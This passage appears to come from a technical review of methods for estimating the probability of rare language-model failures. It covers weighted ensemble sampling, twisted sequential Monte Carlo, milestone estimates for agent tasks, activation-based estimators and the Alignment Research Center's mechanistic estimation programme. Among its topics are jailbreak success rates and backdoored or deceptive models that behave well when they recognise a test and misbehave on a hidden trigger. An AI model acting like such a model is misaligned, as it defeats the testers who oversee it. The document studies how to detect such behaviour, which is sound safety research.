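Resampling also leaves the expected sum of wᵢψᵢ unchanged. Suppose a bin has total weight W and n places. Each copy has weight W/n and comes from walker i with probability wᵢ/W, so on average it contributes (W/n) · Σ(wᵢ/W)ψᵢ. Together, the n copies contribute Σwᵢψᵢ on average, the same as the bin contributed before resampling. When generation ends, each ψᵢ is 1 or 0 and the sum over all walkers is the estimate, so the estimate's expected value is π(x).

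The argument holds however the tester chooses the bins. They can even change during the run, as long as they depend only on what has happened so far. Tied scores cause no bias here, though they can make the estimate from a careless version of subset simulation a hundred times too high.

#### Why the bins still decide the accuracy

Resampling a bin adds

W²V/n

to the variance, where V is the variance of ψ among the bin's walkers. If they all have the same ψ, as in the six-word example, resampling costs nothing. Now suppose that a bin holds 100 walkers of equal weight, one with ψ = 0.5 and 99 with no chance of a hit, and that it gets 50 places. The promising walker then disappears with a probability of about 60%. In a bin of its own it would have been certain to survive. Extending the walkers adds variance as well, most of all when a walker with a large weight reaches a point where the next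 few tokens decide the outcome. Liu and colleagues prove that with poor bins the whole procedure can be less accurate than plain Monte Carlo.

So the bins need a signal that correlates with ψ. The judge's score for the text so far measures how toxic a story already is, and early on most stories that will turn toxic look like all the others. Liu and colleagues therefore begin with the model's activations, which earlier research had found to contain information about the safety of an answer before it is written. They average a layer's activations over the tokens generated so far and group similar averages by k-means, a standard clustering method. Later in the answer they switch to bins based on the judge's score. Neither signal requires training, and each only has to separate prefixes whose ψ differs, not estimate ψ itself.

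### Twisted sequential Monte Carlo

Weighted Ensemble leaves the model's choice of tokens alone. Twisted sequential Monte Carlo changes that choice as well. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) developed it for language models in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, as a general way to sample text that has to meet a condition which can only be checked at the end. They train a function, the twist, to approximate ψ, and use it to adjust the probability of each possible next token v. If the twist were exact, the adjusted probabilities would be

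Q(v | z) = P(v | z) · ψ(zv)/ψ(z)

where zv is the prefix with v added. Over a whole answer, the ψ in each numerator cancels the ψ in the next denominator. What remains is P(y)h(y)/π(x), the ideal proposal of importance sampling, which gives every answer the same weight.

A learned twist is only approximate, so the prefixes have different weights. The algorithm periodically resamples, copying prefixes with large weights and dropping those with small ones. *Foresight* (2026), which applies the method to rare events in other random processes, notes that any positive twist keeps the estimate unbiased. As with the bins, a bad twist only makes the estimate noisier.

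Learning the twist is the difficult part. Zhao and colleagues' training method, contrastive twist learning, raises the twist on prefixes of answers that meet the condition and lowers it on prefixes that the twisted model writes itself. If only one answer in 100,000 is a hit, the method has almost no hits to learn from. Kim, Nam and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Constrained Language Generation via Self-Distilled Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, met this problem when the wanted text was unlikely under the original model, and proposed training repeatedly on the model's own output. *Foresight* avoids the problem more neatly by starting a simulation inside the rare event, letting it relax back to normal, and reading the paths in reverse. That works for a process with a long-run equilibrium, which text generation doesn't have.

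*Adaptive Multilevel Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (August 2026), by four of the five researchers behind the language-model version of Weighted Ensemble, uses levels as subset simulation does. The method trains the twist on answers with progressively higher classifier scores, according to *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026). Mildly toxic stories are common enough to find by ordinary sampling. A twist trained on them will also produce some worse ones, which can serve as examples for the next level.

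This method needs a graded score, so Xun and colleagues left it out of their benchmark. They argue that most failures can't be graded, since an agent either tries to break into a website or doesn't. Using only yes-or-no labels, they tested contrastive twist learning and several other ways of training a sampler. The tests covered 21 tasks with Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small chat model. The target events were simple text patterns, such as a swear word or a mention of goblins, with probabilities from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹. For comparison, they took true hits from a billion sampled answers.

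With the same amount of computation, twist learning reproduced the distribution of these hits no better than plain fine-tuning on hits found by ordinary sampling. The training methods mostly failed on the rarest tasks, where they found few hits to learn from. Samplers that were closer to the true distribution also gave better probability estimates, so the result matters for estimation too. The result isn't evidence against the multilevel version, which is designed to avoid this shortage of hits but can't run on these tasks.

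### Toxic stories and jailbreaks

Liu and colleagues compared Weighted Ensemble with the 2024 version of twisted sequential Monte Carlo and with Angell and colleagues' steered copy. In the main test, TinyStories-33M, a very small model trained on children's stories, continues a story about a girl who finds a huge cabinet in the living room. The target event is a continuation that a toxicity classifier scores above a threshold. They estimated its probability at 1.24 × 10⁻⁵ by plain sampling of 1,048,576 stories. They ran each method about 40 times, with 14,336 samples per run.

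| Method | Average estimate | Standard deviation of one run | Runs that returned zero | Efficiency relative to plain Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Monte Carlo (calculated) | 1.24 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 84% | 1 |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 1.37 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 12.5% | 0.5 |
| Steered copy | 1.67 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 10.9% | 0.6 |
| Weighted Ensemble, random bins | 2.14 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 91.2% | 0.2 |
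| Weighted Ensemble, judge's score | 1.86 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.9% | 0.4 |
| Weighted Ensemble, activations then score | 1.29 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.9% | 2.2 |

The last column shows the variance of plain Monte Carlo divided by the variance of each method. Liu and colleagues report this ratio only for Weighted Ensemble. The ratios for the two proposal-based methods are calculated from their standard deviations.

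Liu and colleagues rank the methods mainly by how far the average estimate is from the reference, which is 4% for the version in the last row and 35% for the steered copy. These distances mean little because the reference is based on about 13 hits, which gives it a relative error of 28%, and every average in the table is within one standard error of it. The spread of single runs is more informative, and by that measure using the best version of Weighted Ensemble is equivalent to doubling the budget. Two other versions that begin with activations had efficiencies of 2.0 and 1.0.

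The drop in zero estimates is much larger, from 84% to about 3%. (The percentages for Weighted Ensemble are consistent with 34 runs, not the 40 that Liu and colleagues state.) One run would nearly always show a tester that the event is possible, but it would still estimate the probability poorly, since the standard deviation is 1.6 times the true value. Twisted sequential Monte Carlo and the steered copy also return few zeros, but their estimates vary more than those from plain sampling, probably because most are too low and a few are far too high.

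Common diagnostics would not have revealed this. With bins based on the judge's score alone, 97% of the finished stories were hits, but the variance was 2.6 times that of plain Monte Carlo. Walkers copied from one prefix share its history, so hundreds of hits can carry only as much information as a few independent ones. The random bins had the highest effective sample size, 4,085, but returned zero nine times out of ten.

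The second test used jailbreaks on larger models, with 1,024 answers per run and five runs. For Llama-3.1-8B the averages were:

| Category | Reference (10,000 answers) | Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | Steered copy | Weighted Ensemble, activations then score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 1.18% | 1.79% | 2.23% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 0.79% | 2.13% | 3.19% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0 | 0.57% | 0.31% |

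Weighted Ensemble comes closest in all three categories, with errors of 14%, 16% and 26%. But these events are not rare, and the average of five plain Monte Carlo runs of the same size would have standard errors of about 9%, 7% and 28%. Weighted Ensemble beats two methods that do badly in this test, but there is no evidence here that it beats ordinary sampling.

Weighted Ensemble does have a clear advantage when the tester changes the definition of the event afterwards. For a story about a rhinoceros, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold from 5 to 3, which raised the reference probability from 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.9 × 10⁻⁴, and reused the old samples. The two proposal-based methods then gave estimates about 60% too low, because their proposals concentrate on the original event and rarely produce the milder stories that now count. The versions of Weighted Ensemble that use activations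 gave estimates within about 2% of the reference. The walkers in Weighted Ensemble are ordinary outputs of the original model, each with a known weight, so they can be used to estimate the probability of any event, although the bins may suit some events badly.

### Milestones in agent tasks

An agent's run also unfolds step by step, and researchers estimated the probability of rare successes in such runs in stages before anyone tried this on text. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong et al., 2024) estimated how likely an agent was to complete tasks that it almost never managed in full. Its milestone method divides a task into ordered steps, starts the agent at the beginning of each step as if it had completed the earlier ones, and multiplies the success rates. If an agent passes each of four milestones 10% of the time, the estimate is 10⁻⁴, which takes only a few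 hundred short runs to obtain.

In *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) tested this on ten tasks involving code, logic and mathematics, most of them from the GAIA benchmark. For each task, they ran GPT-4o, or GPT-3.5-turbo if the task was easier, 100 times from start to finish and 100 times per milestone. The product worked well when a full run counted as a success only if the agent submitted the right value at every milestone in the right order. The true rate then fell outside the 97.5% confidence interval for one of the ten tasks. When only the final answer counted, the true rate fell outside the interval for seven tasks, and the product was consistently too low.

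The gap arises because the product estimates the probability of succeeding by way of every milestone in order, which can't exceed the probability of succeeding by any route. Højmark and colleagues chose highly sequential tasks, which favour the method. They expect a wider gap in work such as debugging a large codebase, where an agent can begin in several places. Success on their tasks was also common by the standards of rare-event estimation, since they had to be able to measure its rate with 100 runs.

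Prepared starting states can introduce a different error. Phuong and colleagues started the agent from a solution written by a person, whereas Højmark and colleagues reused states that the agent had reached itself. A clean, human-written start may make the next step easier than it would be in a real run. If it doubled the success rate at the last three of four milestones, the product of the four rates would be eight times too high. The estimate can therefore be too high or too low.

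For tasks that agents could not complete even in stages, Phuong and colleagues had an expert choose among several possible actions at each step. If the expert chose the i-th most probable action, the estimated probability of success was multiplied by 1/(i(i + 1)). Højmark and colleagues point out that this is importance sampling with the wrong weights. The factor is at most 1/2, even when almost any action would work, so after ten such steps the estimate for a near-certain success would be at most 1 in 1,024. In their tests, the estimates were far too low and hardly correlated with the true rates.

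They suggested weighted ensemble sampling as a possible improvement two years before Liu and colleagues applied it to text. Milestones could then define the bins instead of the factors. An agent that skipped a milestone would be placed in a less suitable bin, but its success would still count. The tester would have to copy the agent's files and environment along with its text. Liu and colleagues' experiments don't cover agents.

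Later work has focused on what to conclude when every milestone run fails. The product of the estimated success rates is then zero, but this doesn't show how likely an agent is to succeed over many attempts. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) shows that this probability depends on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failure. If p is the success rate at each of k milestones and B is the total number of tries at individual milestones, then when success is rare, the probability of finishing the task is about Bpᵏ if each failure sends the agent back to the start, and about (Bp)ᵏ/k! if it keeps its progress.

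With four milestones and ten failed runs at each, a tester can be 97.5% confident that the probability of finishing stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts in the former case, but for only 10 in the latter. Both figures assume that the agent cannot bypass a milestone and that its chances in real use never exceed those from the prepared states. Højmark and colleagues' results give reason to doubt the first assumption, and the milestone runs do not test the second.

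## Estimates from a model's internal activations

Importance sampling and splitting give an estimate of zero if their search never reaches a failing prompt or answer. Other methods try to estimate the probability without finding an input that causes the failure. The tester runs the model on ordinary prompts, records its activations (the lists of numbers it computes internally) and infers from their distribution how often to expect a failure.

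### A probability without an example

Wu and Hilton describe a case where the probability of an output is easy to estimate even though finding an input that produces it is computationally infeasible. Suppose a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its prompt. SHA-256 is a standard cryptographic function that turns any text into 256 bits. Changing one letter of the text scrambles the whole output, so splitting and importance sampling have no score to use that rises as a text gets closer to the right one. But the outputs look random, so a tester can treat all 2²⁵⁶ of them as equally likely and estimate the probability of any one as 2⁻²⁵⁶, or about 9 × 10⁻⁷⁸.

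This estimate is a best guess that relies entirely on an assumption about how the function behaves. If D contains only a million different prompts, almost every possible output has a true probability of exactly zero, and 2⁻²⁵⁶ is correct only as an average over all outputs.

### Gaussian Logit Difference

The simplest method based on a model's internal activations is Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD), which Wu and Hilton use as a baseline. The target event is again that a chosen token gets the highest logit.

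1. Draw n prompts from D and run the model once on each.
2. For each prompt, subtract the highest logit from the target token's logit. The result is zero if the target token wins and negative otherwise.
3. Compute the mean μ and standard deviation σ of these differences.
4. Treat the difference as normally distributed and calculate the probability that it is zero or more. This equals Φ(μ/σ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

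In the six-slot model, suppose the target logit is 6 below the highest logit when a prompt contains no trigger words, and each trigger word closes the gap by 1. The difference then has a mean of −5.4 and a standard deviation of 0.73, so a failure lies 7.3 standard deviations above the mean. The normal distribution gives this a probability of about 10⁻¹³, but the true value is 10⁻⁶. More samples would not correct this ten-million-fold underestimate, because the normal curve fits common prompts well and is wrong only in the tail.

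Hilton says that a normal distribution fitted to the bulk of the logits also failed to describe their tails in real language models. The useful part of that work was the idea of splitting the activations into two pieces.

### Quadratic Logit Decomposition

Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) uses this split but not the normal distribution. It works on the model's final activation, which the model multiplies by a fixed matrix to get the logits. In the benchmark models, this activation has 512 numbers.

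1. Draw n prompts from D, run the model on each and record the final activation.
2. Whiten the activations. This is a change of coordinates after which every coordinate has variance 1 and no two coordinates are correlated in the sample.
3. Choose a direction in the whitened space. Wu and Hilton use the direction of the shortest vector that makes the target token win.
4. Split each activation into a, its component along this direction, and b, everything else.
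5. Add every a to every b. This gives n² combinations, of which n are the original activations and the rest are artificial.
6. Report the fraction of the n² combinations in which the target token has the highest logit.

With the benchmark's budget of 65,536 model calls, step 5 gives about 4.3 billion combinations, but the algorithm does not have to check each one. For a fixed b, every logit changes linearly with a, so the values of a that give the target token the highest logit form a single interval, which may be empty. The algorithm sorts the a's once, then looks up how many fall in the interval for each b. The work therefore grows only slightly faster than n.

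#### What recombination gains

Suppose that in the six-slot model, a depends only on the first three slots and b only on the last three. Among 10,000 prompts, about ten have all three trigger words in the first half and about ten have all three in the second half, but probably none has all six. Recombination pairs each of the ten a's with each of the ten b's, which gives 100 failing combinations out of 10⁸ and an estimate of 10⁻⁶. The relative error is about 45%. Reducing it to 10% would take 200,000 runs, whereas plain Monte Carlo would need 100 million runs to reach the same error.

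If a failure with probability p requires two independent conditions that each have probability √p, the number of runs needed grows with 1/√p instead of 1/p. The gain shrinks if the conditions have unequal probabilities. If *a* alone decides whether the model fails, recombination adds nothing, because a sample without failures contains no value of *a* that could cause one.

#### Where the independence assumption enters

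Step 5 treats a and b as independent, so that any a could occur with any b. Whitening only ensures that they are uncorrelated. Parulekar and Liu point out that zero correlation implies independence only under stronger assumptions, such as a joint normal distribution. They also note that language-model activations have large outliers that can remain after whitening.

Suppose the three trigger words in the first half appear only in recipes, and the three in the second half only in contracts. No prompt then contains all six, so p is zero, but QLD still estimates 10⁻⁶. Or suppose that one in 100 prompts with the first three words also contains the other three, instead of one in 1,000. Then p is 10⁻⁵, and QLD's estimate is ten times too low. A sample of 10,000 prompts would not reveal either problem, because only about ten of them contain the first three words.

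More samples reduce the random error but not the error from this assumption. Wu and Hilton found that QLD's accuracy levels off as the number of samples grows.

#### Results on the benchmark

Wu and Hilton scored all their methods with the Itakura–Saito loss. If r is the true probability divided by the estimate, the loss is r − ln r − 1. An estimate that is ten times too high therefore gives a loss of 1.4, and one that is ten times too low gives a loss of 6.7. On average, QLD ranked third, after the two importance sampling methods. GLD's average loss was much closer to that of plain sampling, which at this budget amounts to guessing the same constant for every token. The losses varied a lot between input distributions.

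Parulekar and Liu found that, in individual estimates, QLD avoided the zeros that importance sampling often returned for the rarest tokens. However, QLD's estimates were generally too high, most of all for those tokens.

QLD has two practical advantages that the losses do not measure. It can reuse one set of activations for every target token, whereas importance sampling needs a new search for each. It also needs only samples from D, so a company could apply it to prompts from its own traffic logs.

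### GA-AMLS: splitting on activations

Parulekar and Liu's own method, Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS), from July 2026, applies splitting to the model's activations instead of prompts. RareTrap's moves also change a list of numbers instead of a text, but those numbers are not the model's activations.

1. Run the model on prompts from D and record the activations just before the last normalisation step, which rescales each activation to a standard size. Whiten them.
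2. Fit a probability distribution, called the prior, to the whitened activations. Parulekar and Liu give each coordinate its own Student-t distribution, a bell curve with heavier tails than the normal, and treat the coordinates as independent.
3. Score an activation by undoing the whitening, passing the result through the model's last steps, and subtracting the highest of the other logits from the target logit. A score of zero or more is a hit.
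4. Run splitting on a population of activations, as subset simulation does on prompts, until the level reaches zero.

The MCMC moves use the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm. From the current activation u, the algorithm proposes

u′ = u + h·∇log π(u) + √(2h)·ξ

where π is the prior, h is the step size and ξ is random normal noise. The gradient term pulls the activation towards values that are common under the prior, while the rising levels push the population towards the failure. If u′ still reaches the level, the usual acceptance rule corrects for the drift, so that the walk follows the prior restricted to activations above the level. During a warm-up period, the algorithm adjusts h until it accepts about 57% of the moves.

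In Parulekar and Liu's tuning experiments, a random walk without the gradient typically had about twice the loss, even with twice as many steps. On the benchmark, GA-AMLS returned few zeros and its estimates were less biased than QLD's, but its errors varied more from token to token. Their ranking depends on how heavily the loss penalises underestimates.

#### Why the prior decides the answer

With unlimited computing time, GA-AMLS would converge to the probability of a hit under the prior. That probability equals p only if the failing activations have the same total probability under the prior as under D.

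The data used to fit the prior hardly constrain its far tail, which is the part that matters most. A normal distribution exceeds its mean by six standard deviations about once in a billion draws, while a Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom and the same variance does so about once in 3,500. A large sample would show which of these two fits better, but 65,536 activations contain on average only 0.00007 examples of a one-in-a-billion event. The choice of prior affects the results. In the tuning experiments, the loss was typically five times as high with a normal prior.

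Parulekar and Liu traced some severe underestimates, mostly on strings of hexadecimal characters, to the tails of the prior rather than to slow mixing of the random walk. They also acknowledge that, while QLD assumes two components are independent, their prior assumes that all the coordinates are, and so can miss cases where several are extreme together. They argue that the assumption is at least explicit now, and that a better prior could replace it.

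A more basic problem is that the sampler may visit activations that no prompt produces. There are only finitely many prompts of a given length, so their activations are isolated points in a 512-dimensional space, but GA-AMLS moves freely between them. It might assign a probability of 10⁻⁸ to a region where the target token is the model's top output, even though no prompt leads there and p is zero. It can also underestimate p if an unusual prompt produces an activation to which the prior assigns almost no probability. Fitting the prior to real activations keeps the sampler near them at first, but the levels then move it into the regions with the fewest real activations to compare with.

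The method does not produce a failing input, so the tester can't check the estimate by running the model on one. Parulekar and Liu therefore describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence that testers should combine with checks on actual prompts.

### The Alignment Research Center's programme

QLD and GA-AMLS use only activations near the model's output, so they ignore how the earlier layers produced them. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, a post from September 2024, proposes to follow the whole computation. Its authors suppose that the catastrophe detector is itself a neural network, so that the model and the detector together form one large network that outputs 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise. The estimator then works through this network layer by layer:

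1. Describe the inputs by a probability distribution.
2. Apply the first layer to the distribution. The result is usually too complicated to store exactly, so replace it with the closest member of a simpler family.
3. Repeat this for every layer.
4. Read off the probability that the final distribution gives to the output 1.

The simplest family is the multivariate normal distributions, for which the best choice at each layer has the correct means and covariances. Another option is to describe the activations as sums of independently varying features. According to the post, choosing these features is difficult because the usual measure of closeness, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is an average over typical inputs. A feature that matters only in catastrophes hardly affects this average, so the estimator could discard that feature even though it needs it.

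The post illustrates such a method with a detector that flags an action only if it is extreme in 20 separate respects, each controlled by its own model feature, which activates with probability 1/100. The estimated probability of a catastrophe would then be (1/100)²⁰ = 10⁻⁴⁰, which is too small to measure by sampling. This multiplication assumes that the 20 features are independent. If one prompt in a billion activates them all at once, the true probability is at least 10⁻⁹, 31 orders of magnitude higher.

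The Center calls this kind of reasoning the presumption of independence, after a 2022 paper by Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu. The estimator treats quantities as independent by default and revises its estimate when someone points out a reason they are not. Until then, the estimate can be badly wrong. The Center hopes an algorithm can examine the network's weights, find whatever makes the features fire together, and correct the estimate.

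The Alignment Research Center also argues that rough estimates would be enough for its main purpose, detecting a model that behaves well in tests because it recognises them. Such a model will occasionally mistake a test for real use and act harmfully. A harmless model would almost never take a catastrophic action by accident, because such actions are complicated. The two models' probabilities of catastrophe would therefore differ so much that even a very inaccurate estimator could tell them apart.

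### The matching sampling principle

For several years the programme had no clear measure of success. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) proposes one, called the matching sampling principle. This is the conjecture that every network architecture has an estimator that, given the weights and a short explanation of their structure, does at least as well as plain sampling for the same amount of computation. If the budget allows n runs of the network, the estimator's squared error must be at most the variance of the network's output divided by n.

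The estimator must also be "mechanistic", a term that the Center has not formally defined. Roughly, it means that the estimator may not extrapolate from tested inputs to untested ones. Suppose a network takes k-bit inputs, and a rough analysis suggests that its average output is 0. The network is then run on 100 inputs, and the output is 1 every time. Plain sampling would estimate the average as 1. Without an explanation of the pattern, a mechanistic estimator must give 100/2ᵏ, because the test results can change the estimate for only those 100 of the 2ᵏ inputs.

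The explanation is a string of data that an algorithm takes as input. It may be as long as the network's weights and just as incomprehensible to people. In the simplest version of the principle, the explanation could contain the answer itself. The Center rules this out by requiring one explanation to work for many randomly chosen questions about the same network.

Hilton notes that it may be infeasible to tell from a network's finished weights whether it contains a backdoor, which is one reason for allowing an explanation. The Center therefore wants to build the explanation during training, recording each piece of structure as it forms. It conjectures that this would take no more computation than the training itself.

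Matching plain sampling would not be enough for rare events. If p is 10⁻⁶ and the budget is 10,000 runs, the permitted error is about 10⁻⁵, so an estimator that always answers zero meets the accuracy requirement. The Center hopes that an estimator that matches sampling on every network will far outperform it on trained networks, because these have so much structure to exploit. *Competing with sampling* illustrates this with a catastrophe that requires three independent conditions, each with probability 10⁻⁶. A tester who knew this structure could estimate the overall probability of 10⁻¹⁸ from a few million samples, instead of about 10¹⁸.

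### Wide networks with random weights

The strongest result so far is for untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimated the average output of multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) with random weights and normally distributed inputs. Each layer of an MLP multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, then applies a fixed function to each number in the result. This function is usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

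#### Propagating cumulants

The method describes each layer's activations by their cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the means and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Cumulants of third and higher order measure how far the distribution departs from a normal one, for which they are all zero. The algorithm keeps cumulants up to some order K:

1. Start with the cumulants of the input. Every mean is 0, every variance is 1 and all the rest are zero.
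2. At each matrix multiplication, calculate the new cumulants directly from the old ones and the weights.
3. At each ReLU, approximate the function by a sum of polynomials suited to the normal distribution (Hermite polynomials), and use a truncated formula to calculate the new cumulants.
4. At the output, report the first-order cumulant, which is the estimated average.

For example, applying ReLU to a standard normal variable gives a mean of 0.399 and a variance of 0.341. Both values come from a formula, so the algorithm never runs the network on an input.

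Two different neurons in a wide random network are only weakly correlated, so the terms that the truncation omits for them are small. But a neuron is perfectly correlated with itself, and the corresponding terms don't shrink as the network gets wider. Wu and colleagues therefore handle these terms separately. Without that correction, the error stayed about the same however wide they made the network.

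#### What they proved and measured

Let n now be the width of the network, the number of neurons in each layer. Plain sampling needs on the order of n²/ε² operations to reach a mean squared error of ε². Wu and colleagues proved that their best algorithm needs only on the order of n/ε², so its advantage grows in proportion to the width. The proof applies to networks with a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions instead of ReLU. It also requires ε² to shrink at least as fast as 1/n², but no faster than some power of 1/n. The error is an average over random weights, so the error for an individual network may be larger.

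In experiments with ReLU networks of width 256, the best versions did about 1,000 times better than plain sampling with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times better with four. With eight hidden layers, they did worse than sampling once K reached 4. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The algorithms often take longer to run than sampling because nobody has seriously optimised the code, according to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*.

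Wu and colleagues also tested rare events by replacing the last ReLU with a threshold, so that the average output became the probability that a number inside the network exceeds 3. Their algorithm used about as much computation as running the network 5,695 times. With that many samples, plain sampling is worse than always guessing zero when the probability is below about 1.8 × 10⁻⁴. The algorithm still had a relative error under 30% at probabilities 100 times lower than that, and it outperformed every alternative they tested down to about 2 × 10⁻⁸.

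This is good evidence that an estimator can measure the probability of a rare event without sampling one. The method also avoids GA-AMLS's main weakness, because it derives the distribution of activations from the weights and the input distribution instead of from a curve fitted to samples.

#### The distance to a trained transformer

The method works because random weights keep the activations close to a normal distribution, so a few low-order cumulants describe them well. The Alignment Research Center says that training can make particular high-order cumulants much more important, and that the algorithm would then need some form of advice about which ones to track. The center compares its result for random weights to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step, an algorithm that updates the advice after each training step, does not exist yet.

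An experiment by Wu and colleagues may already show the problem. They trained a small network to imitate another by minimising their estimate of the difference between the two. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, and they suspect the estimates got worse as the weights became less random.

Language models differ from these networks in other ways. They contain attention layers, which combine information from different positions in a text and which the theorem does not cover. Their inputs are sequences of words, for which nobody has a simple formula. Many have dozens of layers, while the method already works poorly with eight layers of width 256. Generating a single answer may also take thousands of passes through the network. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* extends the approach to other mathematical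 problems, but these too are randomly generated and have no learned structure.

### Objections and replies

One of several serious objections to the Center's programme is that the probability of a failure may depend on facts about users that the model does not contain. Suppose an analysis of the weights shows that a model fails when a prompt has three unusual properties at once, and each property appears in two of 10,000 sampled prompts. If the properties are independent, the probability of failure is 8 × 10⁻¹². If they always occur together, it is 2 × 10⁻⁴, or 25 million times higher. Researchers cannot tell from the weights which value is correct unless the model has learned how the properties are related.

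The Center has sometimes answered that an estimate only needs to reflect what the model itself "knows". If a model has learned that two properties tend to occur together, the estimator should find that information in its weights. But a model has little reason to learn how often users will trigger its failures, and the Center has not defined precisely what it means for a model to know something in this sense. A model that is deliberately waiting for a signal may well contain an estimate of how likely the signal is, but extracting that estimate from a model disposed to hide it is a different problem, and tracking distributions through the layers doesn't obviously help.

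The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 overview by one of its researchers, gives a better answer. Training may have shaped a model to look safe, so testers should not judge it by its behaviour on samples. But they can reasonably learn about users' prompts by sampling, since nothing has shaped those prompts to deceive them. An estimator could fit a distribution to real prompts and then analyse mechanistically what the model does on that distribution, without having to deduce users' habits from the weights. However, 10,000 prompts would still be unlikely to show how often three rare properties coincide, so the estimate would again depend on the tail of a fitted distribution, as it does in GA-AMLS.

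The Center could also avoid real prompts and use the estimate as a training signal. An adversary would look for input distributions on which the estimated probability of catastrophe is high, and training would then reduce that probability. The estimate would have to be very reliable, because training could otherwise lower it by exploiting the estimator's mistakes, but it would not have to equal the failure rate in real use. Someone would also have to construct distributions of realistic inputs that include the trigger without knowing what the trigger is.

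Hilton replies that finding a suitable distribution is easier than finding a single failing input. For the model triggered by evidence that it is 2032, the tester could randomise the president's name and other details in the news articles, so that some combination might trigger the failure. Suppose one neuron fires in response to the right name and two others fire in response to other details. The estimator could then detect that the model would misbehave if all three fired at once, even if nobody knows what would make each one fire.

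Some triggers would defeat this approach. A model could fail only when its input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factorised. The model could easily check the factors by multiplying them, but a random guess would be right less than once in 10³⁰⁰ attempts. Even a perfect estimate of the failure probability would be too small to influence training. Hilton suggests that a tester might describe a distribution without being able to produce any inputs from it, such as all inputs whose hash begins with a long string of zeros. A tester could describe the correct factors in the same way, but no existing estimator can work with such a description.

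The remaining objection is that the task may be too hard. Suppose a chatbot is given ten random words, and an estimator must give the probability that the chatbot's reply is at least 100 words long and ends in a specific threat. The reply could reach that ending through an enormous number of stories, and it is hard to see how the estimator could add up their probabilities without generating them. If the chatbot can search the web, the estimator would also have to predict what it finds there. Hilton agrees that a useful method would have to handle long outputs and external tools, and calls this requirement "scarily ambitious".

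This objection is weaker if rough estimates are enough to expose a deceptive model. An estimator that is wrong by a factor of a million could still be useful if the harmful model's probability of catastrophe is a trillion times higher than the harmless one's. But the estimator would have to detect the structure that makes the harmful model dangerous, and nobody has shown that one can do this in a trained network. In Wu and Hilton's tests on trained language models, the methods inspired by the programme did worse than importance sampling. The later successes all involve random networks or similar problems.

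*A Mike's-Eye View* says that earlier public discussions of the agenda, including criticism of it, came before much of the recent progress. However, its author admits that the Center does not fully understand a single non-trivial example of learned structure. He writes that finding good examples in simple models would be a major success, and that continued failure to find them would be "a huge red flag".

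## Testing the estimators against known probabilities

Researchers can check the accuracy of an estimate of 10⁻⁸ only if they know the true probability, which they can't determine for most failures of interest. They therefore test their methods on events whose probability they can find another way. They either run the model far more times than the estimator is allowed to, or choose an event whose structure lets them calculate the probability.

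### Where the reference values come from

Wu and Hilton estimated the reference probabilities by brute force, with 2³² samples for each model and input distribution. The smallest ones are still uncertain. An event with probability 10⁻⁹ produces 4.3 hits on average, which gives a relative error of about 48%. At 10⁻⁸ the error is 15%, and at 10⁻⁷ it is 5%. Parulekar and Liu found that about 22% of the benchmark's targets had fewer than 20 hits. Yang and colleagues calculate that estimating a probability of 10⁻⁹ with a 10% relative error would take about 10¹¹ runs.

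Selecting tokens by their measured probability can bias the reference values upward. The benchmark includes a token only if its measured probability is at least 10⁻⁹, which requires at least five hits. A token with a true probability of 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ has a 7% chance of getting that many, and if it does, its reference value is more than twice its true probability.

Yang and colleagues avoid most of this noise for events in which a chosen token v appears somewhere in the answer. The token can make its first appearance at only one position, so the probability of the event is the sum of the probabilities of a first appearance at each position. For a sampled answer y, they add up

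P(v | y₁, …, y_{ℓ−1})

over all positions ℓ up to the first appearance of v, and average this sum over many answers. If the model gives v a probability of 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ at each of 50 steps, a single answer contributes 10⁻⁸ even though v never appears. For the rarest events they tested, the references have estimated relative errors of only 0.74% (GPT-2 Small, 50 tokens) and 1.32% (Gemma-2, ten tokens).

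This shortcut gives a better estimate than any of the methods under test, so those methods must work without it, using only whether the event occurred. It also restricts the test to events defined by particular tokens, because no similar formula exists for an event such as an answer that explains how to make a toxic gas.

### What a tenfold error costs

A loss function measures how far an estimate is from the true probability. For rare events, it should depend on the ratio of the two, because otherwise the most common events would dominate the average loss. The simplest choice is the squared log error, (log₁₀(p̂/p))², where p̂ is the estimate and p is the true probability. This loss is the same for a tenfold overestimate and a tenfold underestimate.

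Wu and Hilton prefer the Itakura–Saito loss, which penalises underestimates more heavily than overestimates. They prefer it partly because it is a proper scoring rule, so honest reporting minimises the expected loss. If a tester thinks p is equally likely to be 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁸, reporting the average, about 5 × 10⁻⁵, minimises the expected Itakura–Saito loss. Under squared log error the best report is 10⁻⁶, which would understate the expected number of failures by a factor of about 50.

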